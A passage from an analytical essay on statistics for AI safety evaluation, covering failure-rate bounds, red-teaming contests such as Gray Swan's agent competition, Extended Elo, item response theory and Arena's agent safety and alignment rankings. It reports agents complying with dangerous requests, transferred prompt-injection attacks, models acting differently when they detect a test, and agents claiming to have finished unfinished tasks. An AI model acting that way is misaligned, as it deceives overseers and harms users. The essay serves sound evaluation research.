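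*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to such priors for this reason, and recommends using whatever is already known about the system. It also warns that a deliberately cautious figure can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a company knows that its current system fails 5 times in 1,000, and a possible replacement has passed 500 tests without a failure. If the company treats the replacement's upper bound, 6 in 1,000, as an estimate, it will keep the current system. But even the first of those neutral priors gives the replacement an expected failure rate of about 2 in 1,000, so the company would probably be keeping the worse system.

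### Aircraft, software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots, because regulators wanted aircraft computers to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated at NASA how much testing that sort of reliability would require. They took a flight-control system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. The average wait for a single failure would be about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. By the rule of three, the test would have to run three times that long without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the system met the target.

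Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive few inputs in use and can be tested quickly. These need far less testing time because the amount of testing depends on the number of inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that gets ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one that gets a single input a day needs only about 16 months. They set the exception aside because aircraft controls don't work that way.

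Chatbots come closer to it. Suppose a tester wants to show that a chatbot fails less than once in a million prompts, each answer takes ten seconds, and the tester can run 1,000 copies at once. The three million tests required would take a little over eight hours. But somebody would still have to judge the answers, a point Butler and Finelli also made about software outputs. At 30 seconds per answer, judging would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. A target of one in a billion would require a thousand times as much testing and judging.

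The software researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem through Bayes' rule. They gave every possible failure rate per hour the same prior weight and asked how long a program would keep working after $t_0$ hours without a failure. The probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

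Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, it must already have done so for a billion hours. Nearly the same formula holds for uses instead of hours. After 500 battles without a failure, a system has about an even chance of completing the next 500 without one, and about a one in two million chance of completing a day with a billion uses without one.

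A critic could object that nobody starts with so little knowledge of a well-built program. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 clean hours, that a program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the person already had to put that chance at 45.8%. The test raised it to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence came from the earlier belief.

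A developer's past successes can support a strong prior, but only up to a point. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ projects so far and you started with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 86% after five projects. Counting those five as successes also requires someone to have already shown that each product met its target.

The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing somebody can pay for. Some readers took the paper to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never proposed one. They also noted that faster, cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, so doubts about whether the test set-up works and recognises failures had become more important.

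The same arithmetic applies to cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

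That is the best case, because even a good car will eventually be in a fatal crash. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. Testing for less severe events takes far less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

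The time needed to drive the required distance depends on the size of the fleet. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepted the conclusion but pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best case. At the 2013 fatality rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, still too few for a precise comparison. Waymo instead reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

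Waymo collected these miles by carrying passengers, so it got the evidence after putting the cars on the road. AI companies could collect evidence the same way, but their users would bear the risk in the meantime. Kalra and Paddock recommend limited pilot programmes, with scheduled reviews and rules that change as the evidence comes in.

### Whether the tests are independent and realistic

All of these calculations treat each test as an independent draw from real use. Suppose a tester's 3,000 prompts are really 300 prompts, each reworded ten ways. If all ten versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the tester has only 300 independent tests, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%.

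A system's answers to the same prompt also vary. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that any one answer to it shows the failure. Many prompts had an elicitation probability below 1%, including jailbreaks that the system usually refused. One clean answer to such a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt is harmless. If its elicitation probability is 1%, the prompt passes a single test 99% of the time, but if 300 people send it, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them gets a failure.

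The rule of three still applies to the average failure rate. If a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from real use, takes one answer to each and sees no failures, the bound of 0.1% holds for the average over prompts. Individual prompts can have higher failure rates, and a tester who sends one prompt 3,000 times learns only about that prompt.

Making the tests resemble real use is harder. Jones and colleagues note that evaluations usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed systems answer billions a day, and that the real prompts may be more likely to cause failures. Companies can make tests more realistic by using prompts from an early release, but people's habits change later. Older software had the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini observed that one operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert results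 from one setting to the other.

Adversarial prompts may not get around this, because a system that survives hard tests can still fail on easy ones. If adversarial prompts were 100 times as likely as ordinary ones to cause a failure, 500 clean adversarial tests would provide as much evidence as 50,000 clean ordinary tests. Engineers use similar reasoning when they test a bridge with a heavier load than traffic will ever put on it. But Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software has any equivalent of a heavier load, because it fails on particular, unobvious combinations of events. An assistant could refuse 500 manipulative requests for a colleague's salary and still put the salary in a routine budget summary. An AI model may also behave differently when something in the prompt reveals that it is a test, in which case even test prompts that perfectly matched everyday topics would not be enough.

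Developers sometimes try to avoid long tests by combining safeguards. Suppose a model complies with one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer reaches the user once in a million dangerous requests. If the same odd phrasing tends to defeat both, the true rate might be 1 in 10,000, and 3,000 tests would still have a 74% chance of finding no failures.

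Butler and Finelli warned of the same mistake with three separately written programs that vote on each output. In their example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so the system would be extremely reliable if the failures were independent. But if two programs actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the tester could believe the system was more than 300 times as reliable as it was. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and did fail together far more often than independence would predict.

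### Whether anyone would notice a failure

A record can be clean because nobody recognised the failures. If judges catch a share $s$ of them, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate becomes $3/(s\,n)$, where $n$ is the number of tests. For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.11% if judges catch 90% of failures and 0.5% if they catch 20%. If they can't see the failures at all, the record gives no bound.

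The last case is realistic for votes on AI agents, which can leak data in emails that voters never see. A thousand battles without a reported leak would then be very weak evidence that leaks are rare. Official crash statistics have the same weakness. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of car crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

### Updates restart the record

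An aircraft computer can run the same software for years, but companies update AI systems often, and a new version may fail where the old one didn't. Suppose a company collects 1,000 clean tests a month and updates its system at the start of each month. After a year it has 12,000 clean tests, which would give a bound of 0.025% if the system had never changed. If only the 1,000 tests of the current version count, the bound is 0.3%.

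Tests run before an update usually still provide some evidence about the new version, because most of the system's behaviour carries over. But they can't rule out a fault that the update introduced. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update adds a fault that causes one failure in 1,000 uses. A million clean tests of the old version leave that 10% unchanged. Getting it below 1% takes about 2,400 clean tests of the new version.

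Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about repairs. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without trouble. This applies strongly to a developer who retrains a model to refuse the prompts that broke it, because retraining can also change its answers to other prompts. Passing the original prompts after retraining shows that the model has learned them, but they are no longer a random sample.

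Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from one command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

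### Attackers who adapt

Attackers break the assumption that the failure rate stays the same from one test to the next. Someone who reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt may have a much better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Jones and colleagues limited their study of misuse to attackers who don't adapt, using prompts that an AI model wrote independently of one another. Independence makes the statistics manageable, but a clean record on such prompts gives no bound on what a persistent person could achieve.

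A record against attackers also goes out of date even when the system stays the same. If somebody discovers a new kind of jailbreak in March, the tests from January and February didn't include it, so its chance of working doesn't depend on how many of those tests there were.

Even for known methods, a tester has to decide what counts as one test. Suppose 100 people each make 30 attempts to break a system, and every attempt fails. If the tester counts these as 3,000 independent attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.1% per attempt. But if some people could break the system and others never could, all 30 of a person's attempts would have the same result. The tester has then run only 100 independent tests, and up to 3% of similar people might still be able to break the system.

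## Attackers of unequal skill

When 3% of people can break a system and the rest cannot, the system's safety depends mostly on whether any of the 3% try, which an average over everyone's attempts doesn't show.

Suppose 1,000 people attack two systems. System A breaks on 1% of attempts, whoever makes them. System B never breaks for 995 of the people, but it breaks on 60% of attempts by the other five, who know a technique that works on it. If everyone makes one attempt on each system, A breaks about ten times (1%) and B about three times (0.3%), so B has the lower average rate. Yet one of those five people needs about two attempts to break B and about a hundred to break A.

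Which system is safer depends on the threat model.

| Who attacks | Chance that A breaks | Chance that B breaks | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random member of the 1,000, with one attempt | 1% | 0.3% | B |
| A random member of the 1,000, with 100 attempts | 63% | 0.5% | B |
| An expert, with five attempts | 4.9% | 99% | A |

The average is the right measure when small losses add up, as when customers talk a shop's chatbot into discounts it shouldn't give. When one break does all the damage, as with the release of a patient database, the best attacker matters more. For this reason, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), a study in which AI models attacked other AI models, scores each target by the highest success rate that any attacker achieved. More capable models were better attackers, with a rank correlation above 0.84 between general ability and average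 success. Somebody who can't break B today might therefore manage it next year with help from a better model.

If the experts also published their technique and it worked equally well for everyone, B's average rate would rise from 0.3% to 60%, even though B had not changed.

Even before that, the average depends on how many attempts each person makes. If each expert makes four attempts for every one by anyone else, the experts' share of the attempts rises from 0.5% to 2%. B's measured rate then rises to 1.2%, which makes B look worse than A. But if a company picks 100 of the 1,000 people at random as testers, it has a 59% chance of picking none of the experts, and the testers would then find no failures in B however long they tested.

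A voting site that collected one prompt from each of the 1,000 people would rank B first. If voters spotted every break and the site discarded ties, B would lead by about 210 Elo points. But neither system could look safer just because it faced weaker attackers, since both respond to the same person in each battle.

Real attackers differ widely in skill. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 217 active players and 11 tasks. About 98% of the players solved the introductory task, but about 34% solved the last one.

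### Extended Elo

One way to deal with unequal attackers is to score them too. *RedTeam Arena*, a 2024 LMSYS blog post, announced a site that did this through a game called Bad Words, in which a player tries to persuade a model to say a forbidden word. Each round matches one player against a combination of a model and a prompt (the task the game sets). LMSYS called its scoring method Extended Elo.

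The method gives each player a skill $s$, each model a strength $m$ and each prompt a difficulty $d$. The probability that the player wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - m - d)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the model and prompt added together to make a single opponent. After each round, the site compares the result $y$ (1 for a break, 0 otherwise) with the prediction and adjusts all three numbers:

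$$s \leftarrow s + \eta\,(y - P), \qquad m \leftarrow m - \eta\,(y - P), \qquad d \leftarrow d - \eta\,(y - P)$$

The constant $\eta$ controls how far one round can move a score. Suppose a player with skill 2 faces a model with strength 1.5 on a prompt with difficulty 1.5, which gives the player a 27% chance of winning. If the player wins and $\eta$ is 0.1, the player's skill rises by 0.073, and the model's strength and the prompt's difficulty each fall by 0.073. The player's chance in a rematch is then 31%.

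Extended Elo needs much less data because it adds a score for the model to a score for the prompt, instead of scoring every combination separately. With 20 models and 500 prompts, it needs 520 scores rather than 10,000. It can also distinguish a weak model from an easy prompt, which a single score for the combination can't do.

The update rule is Elo, the chess rating rule that LMSYS had already dropped from Chatbot Arena. It makes more sense for players than for models, because players learn as they go. The post also counts a forfeited round as a win for the player, presumably by mistake, since that would reward people for giving up.

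Extended Elo records whether the forbidden word appears in the answer, rather than which answer a voter prefers. A program can check this, so the result doesn't depend on how well voters judge. The scores also predict how often a particular player will break a particular model on a particular prompt, an absolute rate that preference scores don't provide.

The failures a program can check most easily are often harmless. A program can detect a rude word, which hurts almost nobody, but deciding whether instructions for a poison would work still takes a chemist. LMSYS did not present the scores as a safety ranking. It described easily persuaded models as "just more controllable", which could be good or bad depending on the use.

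### Item response theory

Exam designers have for decades used similar formulas, from item response theory, to estimate students' abilities and questions' difficulties from the same set of answers. In its simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. In Bad Words, the players are the students, and each combination of a model and a prompt is a question.

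This can correct for who attacked which system. Suppose beginners break one system on 2% of attempts and experts break another on 10%, so the first looks five times as safe. If some people from each group attacked both systems, the fit might put the experts three units above the beginners in skill. The formula then predicts that experts would break the first system on 29% of attempts, compared with 10% for the second. Beginners would break the second on about 0.6%, compared with 2% for the first, so the second system is safer against both groups.

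The correction matters only when attackers spread their attempts unevenly. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of AI agents that had each tried 250 security tasks four times. The model ranked the agents in the same order as their raw success rates, for much the same reason that balanced Bradley-Terry scores follow win rates.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, tested how well the formula describes refusals of harmful requests, treating nine AI models as the students and a refusal as a correct answer. Each model answered each request 40 times. The order of the requests by difficulty hardly changed when the researchers left out any one model. But on new requests, chosen to be about equally likely to succeed or fail against a given model, the predicted refusal rates typically missed the observed ones by 16 to 34 percentage points.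 Chance alone would explain an error of about 8 points. The formula therefore ranks requests reasonably well but poorly predicts how often a particular model will refuse a particular request.

### Techniques that work on one system

Extended Elo assumes that a player who is better against one model is better against all of them by the same amount on the skill scale. The opening example breaks this assumption, because the experts are no better than anyone else against A but far better against B.

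Suppose all 1,000 people attack both systems equally often over a large number of rounds. Under the best-fitting additive scores, an expert would break A on 44% of attempts and B on 17%, but the true rates are 1% and 60%. The fit reproduces each person's total number of breaks and each system's total, so checking those totals would not reveal the error. B would score about 227 Elo points above A, and a bank worried about experts would choose the wrong system.

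A more flexible formula can handle this case. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) uses a version of item response theory that multiplies the gap between skill and difficulty by a number called discriminability. This number controls how sharply the chance of success depends on skill. A low value for A and a high one for B would fit the example well. But if five other people knew a technique that worked only on A, no single skill scale could describe both groups. The site would need a separate score for every pairing of a player with a model. With 2,000 players and 22 models, it would need 44,000 scores instead of 2,022 and would lose most of the saving in data.

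Real attacks do not fit a single scale exactly. *HarmBench* (2024) tested many automated attacks on many models under shared rules. It found that every model was vulnerable to at least one attack and that every attack did poorly against at least one model. If the additive assumption held, the same attack would be the strongest against every model, and it would do well against all of them because each model is vulnerable to some attack.

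In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took attacks that had succeeded against one model in a later contest and reran them on the others. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the rest. None of the attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. These results are roughly what we would expect if attack strength fell on a single scale. They also released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on no closed model, which fits a single scale too, since weak attacks should beat only weak systems.

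But the kind of task affected models differently. Across all models, attacks succeeded more often when agents called software tools (4.8%) than when they operated a computer through its screen (3.1%). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded less often with tools (8.9%) than through the screen (16.2%). A single difficulty score for each task can't describe both patterns. Additive scores are probably good enough for a rough ranking, but they miss the exceptions that an attacker looks for.

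Bad Words might have provided a better test, because it attracted thousands of players. LMSYS promised a write-up of the method and said it would release the data after a short delay, but neither seems to have appeared. Arena's *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform*, a version of the original announcement, still describes the data release as a plan. The project seems to have lapsed without a formal ending. LMArena still listed red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, among its areas of work in a 2025 community update, but when it announced that it was becoming a company, it gave examples of evaluations in web development, code repositories and search.

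### The 2025 competition

A much larger public record comes from a contest that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break rules, for instance by revealing confidential data. The organisers kept the agents' underlying models anonymous. Gray Swan (2025) counted about 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 breaks across 22 models and 44 target behaviours. Almost 2,000 people took part, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the results.

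On average, about one attempt in 29 succeeded, but the best attackers made every model fail on every behaviour. Zou gave both kinds of figure in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, rounding the average to one violation in 25 chats. The best-attacker result is more alarming, but it can't be used to rank the models because they all did equally badly, so any ranking had to come from the averages.

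Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* puts two versions of the same model at the top. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on had 1,636 breaks in 112,513 chats, or 1.45%. With the mode off, it had 1,942 breaks in 120,639 chats, or 1.61%. If every chat were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0145 \times 0.9855}{112{,}513} + \frac{0.0161 \times 0.9839}{120{,}639}} \approx 0.00051$$

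or 0.051 percentage points. The gap of 0.156 points is about three times as large, and chance would produce a gap of that size only about once in 450 contests. Reasoning would seem to make the model slightly safer.

But the chats were not independent, because each participant made many of them, and one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household. If each person makes $k$ attempts, the variance grows by a factor of about

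$$1 + (k - 1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike one person's results are. It is 0 if the attacker makes no difference and 1 if each person always succeeds or always fails. In the opening example, $\rho$ is 0 for system A and 0.6 for system B.

If clustering multiplies the variance by ten, the standard error rises to 0.161 points. The gap between the two versions of Claude is slightly less than that, so it provides almost no evidence that either is safer. The 2,000 participants averaged about 60 chats with each version, so a $\rho$ of 0.15 would be enough to cause the tenfold increase. A $\rho$ of about 0.025 would be enough to make the difference statistically insignificant.

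### How the breaks were spread

The leaderboard also lists the 100 most successful participants, who made up about 5% of all participants but account for about 46,000 of the roughly 62,650 breaks on the site, or 74%. They averaged about 460 breaks each, compared with about nine for everyone else. The top five tied at 924, probably the maximum, since the participants' table counts only one break per person for each behaviour on each model.

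This concentration makes strong clustering plausible but doesn't prove it, because the leaderboard doesn't list how many attempts each person made. If the top 100 also made 74% of the attempts, they were more persistent than the others but no more skilled, and clustering might be mild. Those counts would allow a direct estimate of $\rho$.

The tenfold figure may overstate the problem for this comparison, because many of the same people probably attacked both versions of Claude. A skilled attacker raises both rates, so part of that effect cancels when we subtract one from the other. A better analysis would compare the two versions within each person's results. An analyst could then repeat the comparison on thousands of random resamples of the participants, rather than of the chats, and see how often the two versions changed order.

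Large gaps between models remain clear after any reasonable correction. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model in the contest, broke in 6.48% of its chats, compared with 1.45% for the leader. Even with ten times the variance, that difference is more than 16 standard errors. The contest can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it probably can't rank models with similar break rates.

Dziemian and colleagues found similar concentration in their follow-up contest, where 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and achieved 8,648 breaks. They warn that a few skilled participants "disproportionately influence the results". The largest group of nearly identical successful attacks in their curated set contained 63 attacks, which worked across nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. One person wrote all 63, so an analysis that treats them as independent successes counts one discovery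 63 times.

They also give reasons to trust the broad ranking. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and models with more attackers did not clearly have higher break rates. The order of the models also stayed largely stable during the contest. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This time the best-attacker measure also separated these two models, since at least one person broke Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios and nobody broke Opus in more than 13. Gray Swan kept repeating the contest until at least August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also describes a larger public contest that followed.

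### Whether success rates are comparable

Readers often compare attack success rates from different papers and companies, whose testers had different skills, goals and numbers of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that these comparisons often provide no sound evidence about which system is safer. In their account, a success rate estimates a probability defined by the threat model, so two rates with different threat models estimate different things, however large the samples. Comparing them is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

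For example, one study reported an 89% success rate for a new attack method and 31% for an older one on the same model. The new method produced 392 answers to each request to choose from, while the older method produced only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so we can't tell from these rates which method is better.

Differences in skill have the same effect. Suppose one company tests system B with 50 hobbyists who don't know the technique and reports a success rate of 0%. Another company tests the same system with the five experts and reports 60%. Both companies report their results accurately, but a reader who compared the two numbers would conclude that they came from different systems, one much safer than the other.

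Differences in attackers' skill matter much less if the same people attack every system under the same rules, as in the Gray Swan contests. Using a shared set of attacks removes the live attackers altogether. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all the models that could accept them. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, a difference that can't be due to who attacked which model.

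A shared set of attacks is fairer, as this reply says, but it measures only how well models resist the attacks in that set. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to break in the live contest, yet it did better on the shared set than both Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Most of the shared attacks came from breaks of weaker models, so the choice of attacks affects the ranking. A fixed set also can't adapt to a new system as a person can, and Zou warns that good results on fixed tests can create a false sense of security. In the opening example, a shared set would miss B's weakness unless one of the experts had contributed to the set.

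Standard rules don't guarantee accurate judging either. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge who is right 80% of the time on two equally vulnerable systems can report attack success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They also cite a published test of one attack on two Claude models. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

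Shared rules therefore make large differences within one contest credible, but rates from different contests still aren't comparable. Testers could help by describing their attackers. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic asked applicants to its testing programme whether they were newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bug hunters, and reported the experience levels of the 405 people it invited. Publishing each person's attempts and breaks would be even more useful. For system B, readers would then see that 995 people had no breaks and five succeeded in more than half their attempts, which they can't tell from the average of 0.3%.

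## Failure rates, repeated attempts and the cost of a break

The direct alternative to voting is to define a failure, run a stated number of tests, and report the share that failed with a confidence interval. Arena, the best-known voting platform, used this method instead of votes for its first ranking of how AI agents respond to dangerous requests, published on 3 December 2026.

### Arena's agent safety ranking

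凤凰网 reported that Arena searched 180,000 of its visitors' real conversations and picked out 735 requests that a system ought to refuse, involving cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. Arena ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models worked as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access and no real accounts to damage. Other models graded whether they had helped with the request.

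That makes 3,675 runs per model. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2%. The models helped with scams (18.9%) more often than with cyberattacks (11.6%).

If perfect voters had compared the same runs, with ties counted as half a win, Inkling would have scored about 150 Elo points above the MiniMax model, but the scores would not have shown how often either model complied.

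If all 3,675 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the MiniMax model would be 44.2% plus or minus 1.6 points. But a model that complies with a request once will often comply with it again, so the five runs of each request are not independent. In the worst case, all five always agree and Arena has only 735 observations, which widens the margin to 3.6 points. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web-programming framework, took the same cautious approach with its benchmark of AI agents. It ran each task three times and told readers to treat the scores as 21 observations, not 63. Even with only 735 observations, Inkling's lead over Kimi is nearly four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

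Deciding what counts as a failure is the harder problem. In 29.5% of cases, the model took some action before finally refusing. That action might have been opening a folder or sending an email, but a voter who read only the final message would see a refusal either way. The model's first move also strongly predicted the outcome. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text. This doesn't prove that making a model write first would make it safer, because some requests may both invite immediate action and be harder to recognise as dangerous.

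A count also misses any failure that nobody thought to define. In the Ruby on Rails benchmark, the model Muse Spark 1.2 began many of its runs by listing its system's settings, which exposed one of the project's secret keys. The organisers found and removed the key values while preparing the run records for publication.

The 15% applies to dangerous requests only. If the 735 were the only dangerous requests in the 180,000 conversations, a model that complied with 15% of them would do so in about one conversation in 1,600. If Arena picked the 735 from a larger number of dangerous requests, the rate would be higher.

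Arena describes the ranking as a preview. No person followed up after a refusal, though a real user might. The test also left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test next in the same way.

### Arena's Alignment Index

In October, Arena added the Alignment Index, which covers misbehaviour that the user did not ask for. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a news report on Arena's latest funding round, the index tracks three agent behaviours: doing something the user never requested, attributing a statement or fact to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished an unfinished task, which Arena calls "deceptive completion". Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

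IT之家 does not describe how Arena detects each behaviour. Pairwise votes probably play no part, because Arena built its agent leaderboard without them. Arena said at the launch that it assigns models to real sessions at random and measures what happens. Two of the original five signals came from the agent's environment: how quickly it recovered from command-line errors, and whether it called tools that don't exist. The other three recorded whether users pressed "approve" or "disapprove", whether they praised the work or complained about it, and whether they accepted the agent's corrections.

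Users' reactions may therefore enter the Alignment Index even if votes do not. They would be good evidence of an unwanted action that the user noticed, such as a deleted file, but poor evidence of a leak in an email the user never read. A user who believed a false claim of completion might also press "approve".

Random assignment solves one problem that troubles comparisons between attack contests, since every model gets a similar mix of users and tasks. But the published score is again relative. With $Y$ for the outcome of a session and $M$ models, Arena's estimate of the effect of model $j$, in its usual form, is

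$$\text{effect}_j = E[Y \mid j] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} E[Y \mid m]$$

This is the model's average outcome minus the average across all models, so, like a Bradley-Terry score, it doesn't show an absolute level. Arena could fix this by publishing the model's average outcome on its own.

Real sessions also contain few rare failures per model. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) drew on 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models in November, or about 15,400 per model. With that many sessions, a model that did something disastrous in one session in 10,000 would have one or two disasters on record, which could prompt an investigation but would be too few to support a ranking.

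Arena has also combined votes with labels for factual accuracy. It labelled more than two million claims in models' answers and included the labels and visitors' preferences in one Bradley-Terry fit, with a default weight of 25% on the labels. The stated aim was to keep both inaccurate and unhelpful models from reaching the top. This is reasonable for everyday errors, which are common enough to affect a quarter of a score. But a leak in one battle in 1,000 would barely affect that quarter, and would affect the total score even less.

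When Arena announced the funding round, it argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once models detect that they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. Its own safety ranking is a fixed test in a sandbox, so the argument about fixed benchmarks applies to it too. Arena has also sold evaluations to AI developers since September 2025, so it has a commercial relationship with companies it ranks. This bears on its neutrality but is not evidence that the rankings favour those companies.

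### Several attempts at the same request

A person who really wants help with a scam will ask again after a refusal. The share of single attempts that succeed is the per-attempt rate. The share of requests that succeed at least once in $k$ attempts is the within-$k$-attempts rate. If request $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$ and there are $N$ requests, the two rates are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

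On Arena's test, the average model complied in about 15% of single runs and with 28.8% of requests at least once in five. For MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, the rates were 44.2% and 68.3%. If every request had the same 44.2% chance on every run, the model would have complied at least once with

$$1 - (1 - 0.442)^5 \approx 0.946$$

or about 95% of them. The shortfall means that compliance was concentrated in certain requests. The model refused about 233 of the 735 requests all five times. On the other 502, it complied in about 65% of runs.

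Without repeated runs, the per-attempt rate shows only that the rate of at least one failure within five attempts is between 44.2% and 95%. The lower limit applies if the model always complies with some requests and never with the rest, and the upper limit applies if all requests are equally risky. Both limits assume that nobody adapts the request between attempts.

The choice of $k$ can also reverse a ranking. For example, system A might comply with every dangerous request 10% of the time, while system B always complies with 15% of the requests and never with the others. A looks safer on a single attempt, with a compliance rate of 10% against B's 15%. Within five attempts, however, A complies at least once with 41% of requests, while B still complies with 15%. A service that blocks an account after one dangerous request might prefer A, but anyone who expects persistent users should prefer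 B.

Five runs per request are too few to predict reliably what would happen in 100. The MiniMax figures fit a statistical model in which 69% of requests succeed 64% of the time and the rest never do. In that case, 69% of requests would succeed at least once in 100 runs. The figures fit equally well if the chance of success varies smoothly across requests, following a beta distribution, with many chances near zero but none exactly zero. The share would then be about 90%. More runs on the 233 requests that MiniMax refused every time would show which estimate is closer.

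Testers of ordinary abilities use the same measures in reverse. They write pass@$k$ for the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in $k$ tries and pass^$k$ for the chance that it succeeds every time. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports a substantial gap between the two for all the models it covers. For safety, pass^$k$ is more useful, with a refusal counted as a success. The MiniMax model refused every time on only 31.7% of the dangerous requests.

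A tester who has run each request $n$ times can also estimate the rate for any smaller $k$. If $c$ of the $n$ runs failed, the estimate for that request is the chance that $k$ runs drawn at random from the $n$ include a failure:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two failures in five runs, the estimated chance of at least one failure in two attempts is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Putting the observed failure rate of 40% into the earlier formula gives 64%, and estimates made this way are slightly too low on average.

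### Time to the first break

Human attackers may work for an hour or a week, and some give up, so their attempts don't come in fixed sets of five. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they measure how long patients live after a treatment, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. The standard solution is survival analysis, which treats those cases as censored. This means it uses the fact that the patients lived at least until the study ended, without guessing how much longer they will live.

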